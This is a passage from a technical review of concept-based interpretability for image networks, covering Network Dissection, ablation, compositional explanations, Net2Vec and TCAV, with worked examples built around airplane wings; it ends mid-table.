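When one person labels every image in a category, the masks are consistent, but they don't show whether other people would draw the same boundaries. If that person always counts the fairing between the wing and the fuselage as part of the wing, every airliner will have the same boundary, and a researcher may mistake it for a fact about wings. The researcher would need a second person's masks to see that the boundary was the first person's choice.

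### Several valid answers to one phrase

Instead of trying to make annotators agree, Carion and colleagues collected their different answers. In one part of the SAM 3 benchmark, three people independently marked whatever a phrase referred to in a picture. They sometimes disagreed about where an object ended, how many there were, or whether the phrase applied at all. The score combines two measures:

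cgF₁ = 100 × pmF₁ × IL_MCC

pmF₁ measures how well two sets of masks match in pictures where the phrase applies, and IL_MCC, a correlation between −1 and 1, measures agreement on whether the phrase applies. Carion and colleagues score a model by comparing its masks with each of the three answers and keeping the best result, which they call the *oracle* setting. A model that drew Ben's wing would get a perfect score even if the other two annotators had drawn Anna's.

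The same procedure gave a human score of 76.2 with the best-matching pair of annotators for each phrase and picture, and 55.5 with a random pair. The correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.87 and the mask score from 77.0 to 63.4 percent, so people disagreed both about whether the phrase applied and about what it covered.

Carion and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the task is inherently ambiguous. This is plausible, but picking the best of three pairs would raise the score even if all the differences came from careless drawing. The figures may also understate the disagreement, because annotators could reject phrases they found too vague to mark. The phrases name all kinds of things, and most don't name parts, so agreement on a part such as a wing could be better or worse.

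If half the training masks for a phrase follow one interpretation and half follow another, the model learns to output both with 50 percent confidence, and users get overlapping, conflicting masks. Carion and colleagues therefore added a component with two alternative outputs, called experts. Each training example adjusts only the expert with the smaller error, so the two can specialise in different interpretations. A small classifier then learns to choose between them. This reduced overlapping detections by 15 percent.

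The component suits ambiguity better than vagueness. Two experts can represent "mirror with frame" and "mirror without frame", but a wing root doesn't have two definite places where it could end. Training more than three experts was hard. The component also adjusts only the confidence in each candidate mask, so it can change how the masks rank but not their shapes. An alternative is to keep the disagreement as a soft label.

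### Refining a concept with borderline images

All of these methods assume that the person who specifies the concept already knows what it should cover. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Agile Deliberation*. They interviewed five professional content moderators, who typically start with a rough definition and refine it by looking at borderline images. They also built a system that helps other people do the same. The system produces a written definition, which a vision-language model then uses to classify images as belonging to the concept or not.

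For "healthy food", the system first proposes subconcepts to include, such as fresh fruit, and others to exclude, such as fried fast food. The user accepts or rejects them after looking at example images. To find borderline cases, a language model then suggests descriptions such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings", an image search finds matching pictures, and the system groups them so that each batch tests only one question, such as how much creamy sauce is acceptable. The user labels the pictures and can explain the decisions. A language model drafts several revised definitions, and the system keeps the one that agrees best with all the user's labels so far, then begins the next round.

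Standard methods choose images to which the classifier assigns a probability near 0.5. Wang and colleagues avoid this because a vision-language model can assign a probability near 0 or 1 to an image that people find doubtful, and a probability near 0.5 to one that they find clear. An image can be hard for the model to classify just because it's blurred, and the user would learn nothing about the concept by labelling it.

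In the evaluation, nine people each defined one concept with the system and another by searching for borderline images themselves, over 18 sessions of 90 minutes. They then labelled 200 new images. Wang and colleagues compared these labels with the classifier's using F₁, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most of the right images and includes few wrong ones. "Paid to play" means images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment.

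| Concept and group | Name and short description only | Automatic expansion | After the user's refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, with the system | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, with the system | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Users of the system gained 10 or 11 points over the short description, more than those who worked by hand, and reported less effort and stress. With so few participants, the comparison between the groups is weak. The people who worked by hand on "healthy food" happened to have an idea of it that already matched the model's, so they had little to gain. Even after refinement, users disagreed with their own classifiers fairly often.

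Nobody in the study refined a concept for part of an object, such as "airplane wing". The method would probably help a user decide what counts as a wing, because a batch of pictures with winglets or blended wing bodies would prompt the user to decide whether to include them and record the decision. But the labels apply to whole images, so a user could approve every picture of an airliner without specifying where the wing begins.

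### How the probe dataset changes the explanation

Even when a concept is carefully specified, the result of matching can depend on the photographs. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) by explaining the same network with two different probe datasets. The network classified photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets were the ADE20K and Pascal portions of Broden, with 19,733 and 10,103 images.

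Ramaswamy and colleagues first used the procedure from *Network Dissection* to name 123 neurons with two datasets, ADE20K and Pascal. For 60 of the neurons, the two names were very different. Neuron 239, for example, was "pool-table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. Neuron 435 was "runway" with one dataset (IoU 0.071) and "airplane" with the other (IoU 0.189). Ramaswamy and colleagues count these two names as similar because airplanes and runways appear together, but someone who read only "runway" would expect the neuron to respond to an empty runway.

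A neuron might respond to both horses and pool tables, and each dataset might reveal only one of the two. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this and found that the name a neuron got from one dataset usually scored below the standard cut-off of 0.04 in the other. Part of the difference may come from the datasets' vocabularies rather than their images. For example, neuron 386 was labelled "autobus" with one dataset and "bus" with the other.

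Their second result used 32 concepts labelled in both datasets, so differences in vocabulary can't explain it. For each concept and each dataset, they computed a direction in the network that separates images with the concept from images without it. Each direction generally worked well on the dataset it came from. But the cosine similarity between a concept's two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only about 0.08. The concepts appeared in different surroundings and with different frequencies in the two datasets. Dogs, for instance, were in 12.0 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20K images.

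Explanations of whole predictions also changed with the dataset, even though the network stayed the same. With ADE20K, the concepts that best predicted the answer "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink, while with Pascal they were plaything and road. Interpreting a feature's name therefore requires knowing which dataset was used to assign it. For example, a feature labelled "wing" using airport photographs may not correspond to wings in photographs taken in flight.

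### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets and bathtubs, it should detect those objects at least as easily as it detects bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the features of a standard image network. They measured success with normalized average precision, which corrects for how common a concept is. The median was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes they are meant to explain. In a dataset of 200 bird species, the medians were 2.3 percent for the concepts and 65.9 percent for the species.

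The same pattern appeared within individual explanations. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 percent, but the five concepts most important for explaining it scored lower: toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1 and screen door 9.6. The explanations for all ten scene classes they examined included at least one concept that scored lower than the class itself. They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, though ease of learning doesn't prove that the network uses a concept.

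The comparison is somewhat unfair because the scene scores came from a network trained specifically on scenes, whereas a Broden concept may have as few as 10 images. A low concept score can therefore reflect scarce or inconsistent labels rather than a hard concept. But a researcher who wants to find "wing" in a network faces the same shortage, and an inaccurate wing detector is a weak basis for claims about wings, whatever made it inaccurate.

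People also have trouble with long lists of concepts. In a study of 125 people, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave three groups lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively and asked them to tick those present in a picture. Participants recognised 71.7 percent of the concepts present when the list had 8, but only 56.8 percent when it had 32. Labels that record only whether an image contains a wing will therefore have gaps if annotators must check for many other things at the same time.

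Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing probe images that resemble the network's training images, but in 2023 few labelled datasets were available. This has become easier. PartImageNet++ provides masks for ImageNet's own training images, so the match is as close as possible for a network trained on ImageNet. For other networks, a researcher can run a model like SAM 3 on the training images, but then has to check by hand where the model draws the boundary of a part such as a wing.

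## Matching single units to labelled image regions

The simplest way to look for the concept "wing" in a trained network is to check, one unit at a time, whether the unit is active where annotators marked wings in a set of images. *Network Dissection* automated this check for every unit and every concept. Many later methods build on it, and much of the debate about naming units concerns its results.

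### The procedure

For a unit k, the procedure has five steps.

1. Run every image x of Broden, the merged probe dataset, through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the values from all images and positions, and find the threshold T_k that only 0.5 percent of them exceed, so that P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between known values with weighted averages. The pixels at or above T_k form the unit's mask, M_k(x).
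4. Compare M_k(x) with the mask L_c(x) of each of the 1,197 concepts c.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score is intersection over union, summed over the images before dividing:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Large regions therefore affect the pooled score more than small ones. Suppose a close-up contains 1,000 wing pixels and a distant view contains 100. If the unit covers 500 wing pixels in the close-up, none in the distant view, and no pixels outside the wings, the pooled score is 500/1,100, or about 0.45. The average of the two images' separate scores would be 0.25.

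*Network Dissection* compares whole layers by counting the different concepts among the names given to their units. It reports that using a cut-off other than 0.04 changes these counts, but the ranking of the networks remains stable.

Bau and colleagues changed several of the settings in 2020.

| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe images | Broden | Validation images from the network's own dataset |
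| Source of the masks | Mostly human annotators | A segmentation model |
| Concepts | 1,197 | 1,825 |
| Activations above the threshold | 0.5 percent | 1 percent |
| Minimum IoU | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Because a segmentation model drew the masks, the researchers could probe the network with the kind of pictures it was trained on, but the masks were less accurate. The segmentation model's average IoU was only 23.4 percent on objects and 28.8 percent on parts, so even a unit that followed the true outlines perfectly could score poorly against its masks.

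The longer list of concepts is also less rich than it looks, because 1,340 of its 1,452 parts are artificial. For each of 335 objects, Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around it as four separate parts. Only about 110 are parts in the ordinary sense, such as "wing".

### Why unit 150 scores 9 percent

In the best-known result of the 2020 version, unit 150, one of 512 units in the scene classifier's last convolutional layer, matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0 percent. Five of the network's classes involve aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. The network's training labels did not include "airplane", and some pictures in these five classes contain no airplanes.

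Bau and colleagues tested the unit as an airplane detector on ImageNet, which has two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane". They classified a picture as an airplane if the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4. The unit's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6 percent.

The two figures are compatible because the peak test needs only one high value, while IoU measures how closely the unit's mask matches the whole object. A unit that was active only on tail fins could find every airplane with a visible tail, though its mask would miss most of each airplane's area. The pictures also differ, since ImageNet photographs focus on a single main object, while an airplane in a scene photograph may be tiny. The unit's map is also coarse, with 14 by 14 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each position therefore covers a square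 of 16 by 16 pixels, about as wide as a distant wing.

The fixed threshold lowers the score further. If airplanes fill a fifth of every picture in the five aviation classes and appear nowhere else, they make up 0.27 percent of all pixels. The threshold is set so that the unit's mask covers about 1 percent of all pixels, so nearly three quarters of the mask must fall on something other than airplanes. The IoU therefore cannot exceed 0.27, and a score of 0.09 means that the mask covers about 38 percent of the airplanes' area. A cut-off chosen for the task, such as the 23.4 in the peak test, can be much stricter.

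The 85.6 percent needs a similar correction in the other direction. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures in each of 1,000 classes. Two of those classes are airplanes, so 100 pictures show airplanes and 49,900 do not. If the unit were right 85.6 percent of the time on both groups, it would correctly identify about 86 airplane pictures and mistake about 7,200 others for airplanes. Unit 150 is much better than chance at telling airplanes from other things, but using it to search a large collection would return mostly pictures without airplanes.

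### What limits the score

The IoU between a unit's mask and a concept can be no higher than the smaller one's share of the pixels divided by the larger one's. For example, a mask that covers 0.5 percent of the pixels can have an IoU of at most 0.5/2, or 0.25, with a concept that covers 2 percent.

| Share of pixels covered by the concept | Highest IoU with a 0.5 percent mask | Highest IoU with a 1 percent mask |
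|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 percent | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 percent | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 percent | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12.5 percent | 0.04 | 0.08 |

A concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels in the images used for scoring can never pass the 2017 cut-off, so even a unit that responded perfectly to "sky" might go without a name. The change from 0.5 to 1 percent doubles the highest possible score for large concepts and halves it for small ones. Scores therefore can't be compared between "sky" and "wing", or between the two versions.

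Comparing the IoU cut-off of 0.04 with chance is more informative. If a mask covering 0.5 percent of the pixels fell at random, its expected overlap with a concept covering 2 percent would be 0.01 percent of the pixels, and the IoU would be about 0.004. The cut-off is ten times that. But a unit can pass it, and be called a "wing" unit, when only 19 percent of its mask lies on wings.

The annotators' choice of boundary changes these numbers only a little for a unit that responds inside the wing. If they count extra surfaces as wing, enlarging it from 2 to 2.2 percent of the pixels, the highest IoU for a 0.5 percent mask falls from 0.25 to 0.23. For a unit that responds to the wing root, the same choice can determine whether it is named for the wing or the fuselage. For example, the fairing might take up 0.4 percent of the pixels, the rest of the wing 2 percent and the rest of the fuselage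 3 percent, with the unit's mask covering the whole fairing and another 0.1 percent on the wing.

| Annotators count the fairing as | IoU with "wing" | IoU with "fuselage" | Resulting name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuselage | 0.04 | 0.11 | Fuselage |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0 | Wing |

The network is the same in both rows. Neither name is quite right, because the unit responds to the junction, for which the list of concepts has no word.

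### Whether people accept the names

*Network Dissection* checked its unit labels with raters recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The units came from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on scenes. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and voted on whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases were the procedure's labels, and others came from people who had looked at the same kind of patches.

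In the last convolutional layer, conv5, raters judged 71 percent of the procedure's names descriptive, compared with 91 percent of the human ones. The comparison covers only the 194 of 256 units for which people had found a valid description. If the other 62 count as failures, the procedure gave descriptive names to about 54 percent of the layer's units.

The journal version by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, breaks the results down by type of concept. The procedure did fairly well on the 16 units that responded to parts, where 75 percent of its names were acceptable, compared with 88 percent of the human phrases. It did badly on textures, where the figures were 39 and 96 percent. In the first layer, where units respond mostly to colours and textures, only 37 percent of all its names were acceptable.

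The raters saw only the strongest patches and judged one phrase at a time. If all 15 patches showed wings of airliners, a rater could reasonably accept "wing", "airplane" or "metal surface". For one unit that people had labelled "horizontal lines", the procedure chose "crosswalk", which fits many of the same patches but implies much more. Zhou and colleagues found a unit in the network GoogLeNet that responded to jets and other white ellipsoids. This resembles the shiny tube in Räz's example.

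### Whether units are special

A unit is one of infinitely many directions in a layer's activation space. If almost any direction matched some concept, the names of units would be little evidence of how the network organises information. *Network Dissection* tested this by rotating the space.

With two units, the idea is easy to follow. Let a be high on wings and b be high on trees. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

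a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (b − a)/√2

Now a′ is high on both wings and trees, and b′ rises with trees and falls with wings. Neither matches wings alone, but no information is lost, because a later layer can recover a and b from the new values. *Network Dissection* applied a random rotation to all 256 units of AlexNet's conv5, and the number of different concepts the units matched fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations reduced it by less.

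Zhou and colleagues checked that the rotated activations were just as useful as the original ones. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes and retrained the upper layers on each set of activations. Accuracy was 51.9 percent with the original activations and 51.7 percent with the rotated ones. A network can therefore do its task about as well without units that match concepts, but training produced those units anyway.

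The test compares units with random directions, which are a weak baseline. A direction chosen to fit "wing" may still match the concept better than any single unit, which is why methods such as Net2Vec combine several units for each concept.

Training also affects how closely units match concepts. In the journal version, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the activations in each layer, considerably reduced the number of matched concepts. Units can also change what they respond to during training, as when one detected roads early on and airplanes later. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network on scenes, only 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their names. A name therefore applies to one trained version of a network and needs to be checked again after each update.

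### Criticism of single-unit matching

Freiesleben grants that the matches are better than random but finds the numbers unimpressive. Among the examples in *Network Dissection*, the best IoU is about 30 percent, and the cut-off for a match is 4 percent. Even in ResNet, the network with the most matched concepts, only a small fraction of units pass that cut-off. Many of the units that pass match the same concept as other units. Up to 37 ResNet units match "airplane", so the network cannot store that concept in any single one of them.

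The ceilings on IoU weaken the first complaint. With a mask of 0.5 percent, an IoU of 0.3 may be close to the maximum, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the unit is imprecise or the concept is larger than the mask. The complaint about the cut-off is stronger, because a unit can pass with most of its mask outside the labelled region.

His main objection is that overlap doesn't measure a unit's functional role, which is the second of his two conditions for representing a concept. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units would only slightly reduce ResNet's ability to detect airplanes.

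Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, make a related point about activation maximisation, a technique that adjusts the pixels of an image until a chosen unit is as active as possible. The resulting images often contain recognisable shapes, but they argue that wing-like elements do not show that the unit represents wings, since the image depends heavily on the one it started from and may contain other patterns that people overlook. They add that cutting a "wing" neuron out of a bird classifier would change its predictions little or not at all, though they offer this as an illustration and report no experiment on such a neuron.

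### What happens when units are removed

Researchers can test claims about a unit's function by ablation, which means forcing the unit's output to zero and measuring what the network gets wrong. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) did this one unit at a time. Removing a unit that responded to beds from a scene classifier lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points.

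For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates these drops, because each class has only 200 test images, but chance can hardly explain a loss of 50 points. The affected classes also made sense: in a network trained on objects, removing a unit for wheels did the most damage to classes in which wheels are an important part. The wheel result is the closest of these to a test of "wing".

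Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups of the same size made almost no difference.

In their "ski resort" experiment, Bau and colleagues tested groups of units of several sizes. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

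| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4 percent |
| The 4 most important | 64.0 percent |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 percent |
| The 492 least important | 77.7 percent |

They ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on other images, so the ranking did not simply reflect quirks of the test set. Removing each class's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0 percent across all 365 classes, again close to chance.

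This evidence contradicts the broad claim that removing a unit changes little. The claim holds for overall accuracy, because a loss on one of 365 classes barely changes the average, but not for particular classes. The evidence doesn't refute Freiesleben's prediction about the airplane units, because Bau and colleagues chose units by how much removing them harmed recognition of a scene, while his prediction concerns units chosen because they share a name, and their effect on airplanes. Testing it would require removing all the units named "airplane", measuring how often the network confuses hangars with other large halls, and comparing the result with the removal of equally many random units.

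A unit's IoU scores contain some information about what the unit does, but not enough to predict it for most units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU scores with all the concepts, which scene class's accuracy would fall most if the unit were removed. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was correct for 38.7 percent of the units, while a random guess among the 365 classes would be correct for 0.3 percent.

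The other result comes from a network that generates pictures of churches. Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree". The generated pictures then had 53.3 percent fewer tree pixels, while the buildings stayed as they were, and the network drew walls that trees had hidden. They had chosen the units by their label, and removing them affected the labelled concept itself, as Freiesleben's condition requires. It took 20 units to remove about half of the tree pixels, so the result supports the view that a group of units, rather than any single one, represents "tree".

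Freiesleben and König also argue that dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, forces networks to spread information across units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed this by applying dropout to the last convolutional layer. Far fewer of its units then matched concepts, and removing any one unit did much less damage. Whether a network has a unit that matches the concept "wing" may therefore depend on whether it was trained with dropout.

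The ablations don't refute the argument about wing-like pictures. A unit that responded to all white ellipsoids would also produce airplane-like images, and removing it would also hurt the recognition of airfields. Ablation can show that a unit matters for recognizing airfields, but determining whether the unit responds to airplanes or to white ellipsoids requires pictures that contain only one of the two.

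### Names made of several concepts

Some units respond to something that no single concept on the list describes. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) labels these units with logical formulas instead of single names. Mu and Andreas combined the concepts' masks pixel by pixel with AND, OR and NOT, and looked for the formula with the highest IoU. For one unit in their scene classifier, they found the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

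The formula "wing AND airplane" could separate airplane wings from the bird wings that Broden groups with them. It can't improve the boundary at the wing root, because the combined mask keeps the edges the annotators drew.

An exhaustive search is impractical. In Mu and Andreas's setting, it would take 2.8 × 10^14 operations, according to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025). Mu and Andreas instead used beam search, which starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. This can miss the best formula because it discards low-scoring partial formulas that might have improved when extended. The 2025 paper therefore proposes a search guaranteed to find the best formula.

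The average IoU over the 512 units was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. A single concept can also be badly misleading. For unit 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The formula with ten concepts scored 0.17 and included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields.

Formulas that combine concepts also help distinguish units that share a name, as ResNet's airplane units do. When each unit in Mu and Andreas's network was named with a single concept, 15 units were called "pool table", and only 42 percent of the names belonged to just one unit. With formulas of three concepts, 97 percent of the names belonged to just one unit.

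Part of the gain in IoU is automatic, however. The longer search still includes all the shorter formulas, so a perfect search could never score lower. Adding a concept with OR raises the score whenever

(pixels added to the intersection) / (pixels added to the union) > current IoU

If the current IoU is 0.05, adding a concept with 6 of its 100 pixels on the unit's mask is enough to raise it, because 6/94 is about 0.06, which is above 0.05. A low starting score therefore makes it easy to add concepts that have little to do with the unit.

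Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand to see whether the formulas made sense. They judged 69 percent to be meaningful combinations and 31 percent *polysemantic*, meaning that the unit responded to at least some unrelated things. Some of the meaningful combinations joined concepts with no obvious link in language. For instance, a person had to look at the pictures to notice that the unit described by "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

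Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict mistakes. One unit that contributed strongly to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks did not make this mistake on the same picture. Such cases link a unit's label to an effect on the network's output, but they are a few selected examples, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

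### Below the top half percent

All of these names describe only the strongest 0.5 or 1 percent of a unit's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searches for a formula with three concepts for each range. A faster search made this feasible by cutting the time per unit from about an hour to under two minutes.

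In the weakest range, the formulas were mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks and got similar formulas for every range. They therefore treat such formulas as default labels that the search produces when activations carry no specific meaning.

| Activation range | Average IoU | Share of units with a default label |
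|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93 percent |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37 percent |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1 percent |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 percent |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0 percent |

The least meaningful names got the highest scores. Common colours cover a large part of every photograph, so they overlap well with any large mask. An IoU of 0.27 for "black OR blue OR grey" is less informative than 0.09 for "airplane", but the scores alone are not enough to tell. La Rosa and colleagues therefore report several measures, including the share of a concept's pixels that the unit's mask covers, which comes from *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021). *CoSy* (2024) points out that single names and formulas both depend on masks, which newer metrics do not use.

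When all five ranges were included, about 85 percent of the units responded to unrelated things, though this too is a judgement by eye. One unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks across its ranges. In other units, the weaker activations surrounded the object that the stronger ones detected, with general concepts such as "sky" or "building" around a more specific one. If a unit responds most strongly to the middle of a wing, its values around the edge may therefore contain information about where the wing ends, which a mask with a single threshold discards.

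## Finding a concept as a direction in feature space

Single-unit matching misses any concept that a network spreads over several units. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue that networks must spread concepts this way, because AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, has only 256 units for the 682 concepts that have masks in Broden. This count is only suggestive, since AlexNet may not need to represent many of those concepts. But Fong and Vedaldi also found units that several concepts share. Unit 66 matches sheep, horses and cows about equally well, with an IoU of about 0.2 for each, and seems to respond to the torso of a grazing animal. The network would have to combine it with other units to pick out sheep.

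A linear model can learn such a combination as a direction in the layer's activation space. The task is to find positive or negative weights for the units so that the weighted sum is high on wings and low elsewhere.

### Learning a mask with Net2Vec

Net2Vec keeps the 0.5 percent thresholds of *Network Dissection*, so unit k counts as active at a position only if its activation A_k exceeds T_k. The predicted mask is

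M(x; w) = σ( Σ w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] )

The term 1[…] equals 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere, and w_k is the unit's weight. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi adjusted the weights so that M matched the annotators' masks as closely as possible. They then counted every pixel with M above 0.5 as part of the concept.

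Suppose one unit responds to straight edges against the sky, a second to painted metal and a third to tail fins, and training gives them the weights 1.2, 0.9 and −1.5 for "wing". On a wing, the first two are active, so the sum is 2.1 and M is 0.89. On the tail, the painted-metal and tail-fin units are active, so the sum is −0.6 and M is 0.35. This keeps the tail out of the mask, whereas the painted-metal unit alone would have marked both the wing and the tail.

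Fong and Vedaldi compared each combination with the best single unit, using images they had not trained on. They did this for masks and for the simpler task of deciding whether an image contains the concept. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single unit.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the mask | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
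| Classifying the image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Combining units improved average performance two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels, and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them. Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* reports that the largest gains in IoU were about 0.4. It charts the average gains for parts and objects but doesn't give exact figures. Scores for parts peaked with 8 units and then fell, while scores for objects peaked with 16. "Airplane" was an exception that kept improving as more units were added.

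The thresholds may explain some of the gain, because they limit a single unit's score on large concepts, whereas a combination can join the masks of many units. This would also explain why colours, which cover large areas, needed 128 units. But the thresholds can't explain all of the gain, because combinations also outperformed single units on the classification task, which doesn't use them.

At conv5, the combination of units produced a worse mask than the best single unit for about a quarter of the concepts. Most of these concepts either had only 10 to 100 training images, too few to fit 256 weights reliably, or filled less than 1 percent of the image on average, which is fewer than two positions in conv5's 13 by 13 grid.

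The two tasks also produced different directions. The nearest direction to "dog" was "cat" (cosine similarity 0.81) when the directions were learned from masks, and "muzzle" (0.73) when they were learned from whole-image labels. Training on whole-image labels rewards detecting anything that tends to appear alongside the concept, so a "wing" direction learned this way will probably be close to "engine" and "fuselage".

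### Testing a direction with TCAV

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) requires only whole-image labels, which take much less work to produce than masks. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* so that users could define a concept with their own pictures. In one of their tests, 30 pictures from an image search were enough.

The user collects images of the concept and a set of random images, and runs both through the network up to a chosen layer. A linear classifier then finds a flat surface in activation space that separates the two sets. The vector v perpendicular to this surface, pointing towards the concept images, is the *concept activation vector*, or CAV. For an image x of class k, the method then computes

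S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the image's activations in the layer, and h_k is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for class k. The gradient ∇h_k shows how quickly that score rises with each activation, so S(x) is the rate at which it rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which this rate is positive:

TCAV = (number of images in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in class k)

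To test "wing" for the class "airliner", imagine a layer with just two activations, one high on long flat surfaces and the other high on metal tubes. Photographs of wings average (6, 4) in this layer, and random photographs average (2, 1). A very simple linear classifier uses the difference between the means, (4, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The class has five photographs:

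| Photograph | Gradient of the airliner score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 2.6 |
| 4 | (2, 3) | 3.4 |
| 5 | (−2, 1) | −1.0 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Because only the sign counts, a value of 0.01 would contribute as much as 3.4. The TCAV score therefore measures how consistently the "wing" direction raises the airliner score, but not by how much.

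Any set of pictures produces a vector, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training with different random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5:

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)

If ten runs for "wing" had a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.10, t would be 7.6, well above the 2.7 needed at the 5 percent level after correcting for testing two hypotheses. With a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.20, t would be 0.95, and the user should discard the result. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores with those of vectors trained on random images in place of the concept, which avoids assuming that a meaningless vector scores 0.5.

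Both tests guard against noise, but not against an error that recurs in every run. If all the wing photographs also show engines, each run will find a direction that also represents engines, and the result will still be significant.

Kim and colleagues also tested the method in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, and varied how often the captions were correct. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each had relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. This is good evidence that the method can work, though captions are much easier to separate from objects than related parts, such as a wing and an engine, are from each other.

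### What a flat boundary assumes

In the two-activation example, the surface runs midway between the two means. If a is the flat-surface activation and b the tube activation, an image counts as "wing" when

0.8a + 0.6b > 4.7

This boundary is sharp, even though people disagree about where the concept ends. Suppose a photograph of a blended wing body has the activations (3, 5). Its weighted sum is 5.4, so it counts as "wing", as a clear case would. The user also has to put such pictures in one of the two training sets or leave them out. Some linear classifiers output a probability, but it depends on the distance from the boundary, and training doesn't make it match the share of people who would say "wing".

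The region on the wing side also has no centre. An image at (60, 40) would count as much more of a wing than the average wing photograph at (6, 4), whereas in prototype theory the best example is in the middle of the category. One flat surface cannot separate two groups from everything between them, which could be a problem if "wing" includes both birds' wings and airplanes' wings. Other methods use curved regions, or distributions of vectors, as in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), but Lee and colleagues note that non-linear methods are harder to interpret.

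### How the negative examples move the boundary

The boundary depends on the negative examples as much as on the pictures of wings. Suppose the user keeps the same wing photographs, network and five airliners, but replaces the random photographs with pictures of airplanes whose wings are out of view. These pictures average (2, 7) because they show a lot of fuselage.

| | Random photographs | Airplanes with wings out of view |
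|---|---|---|
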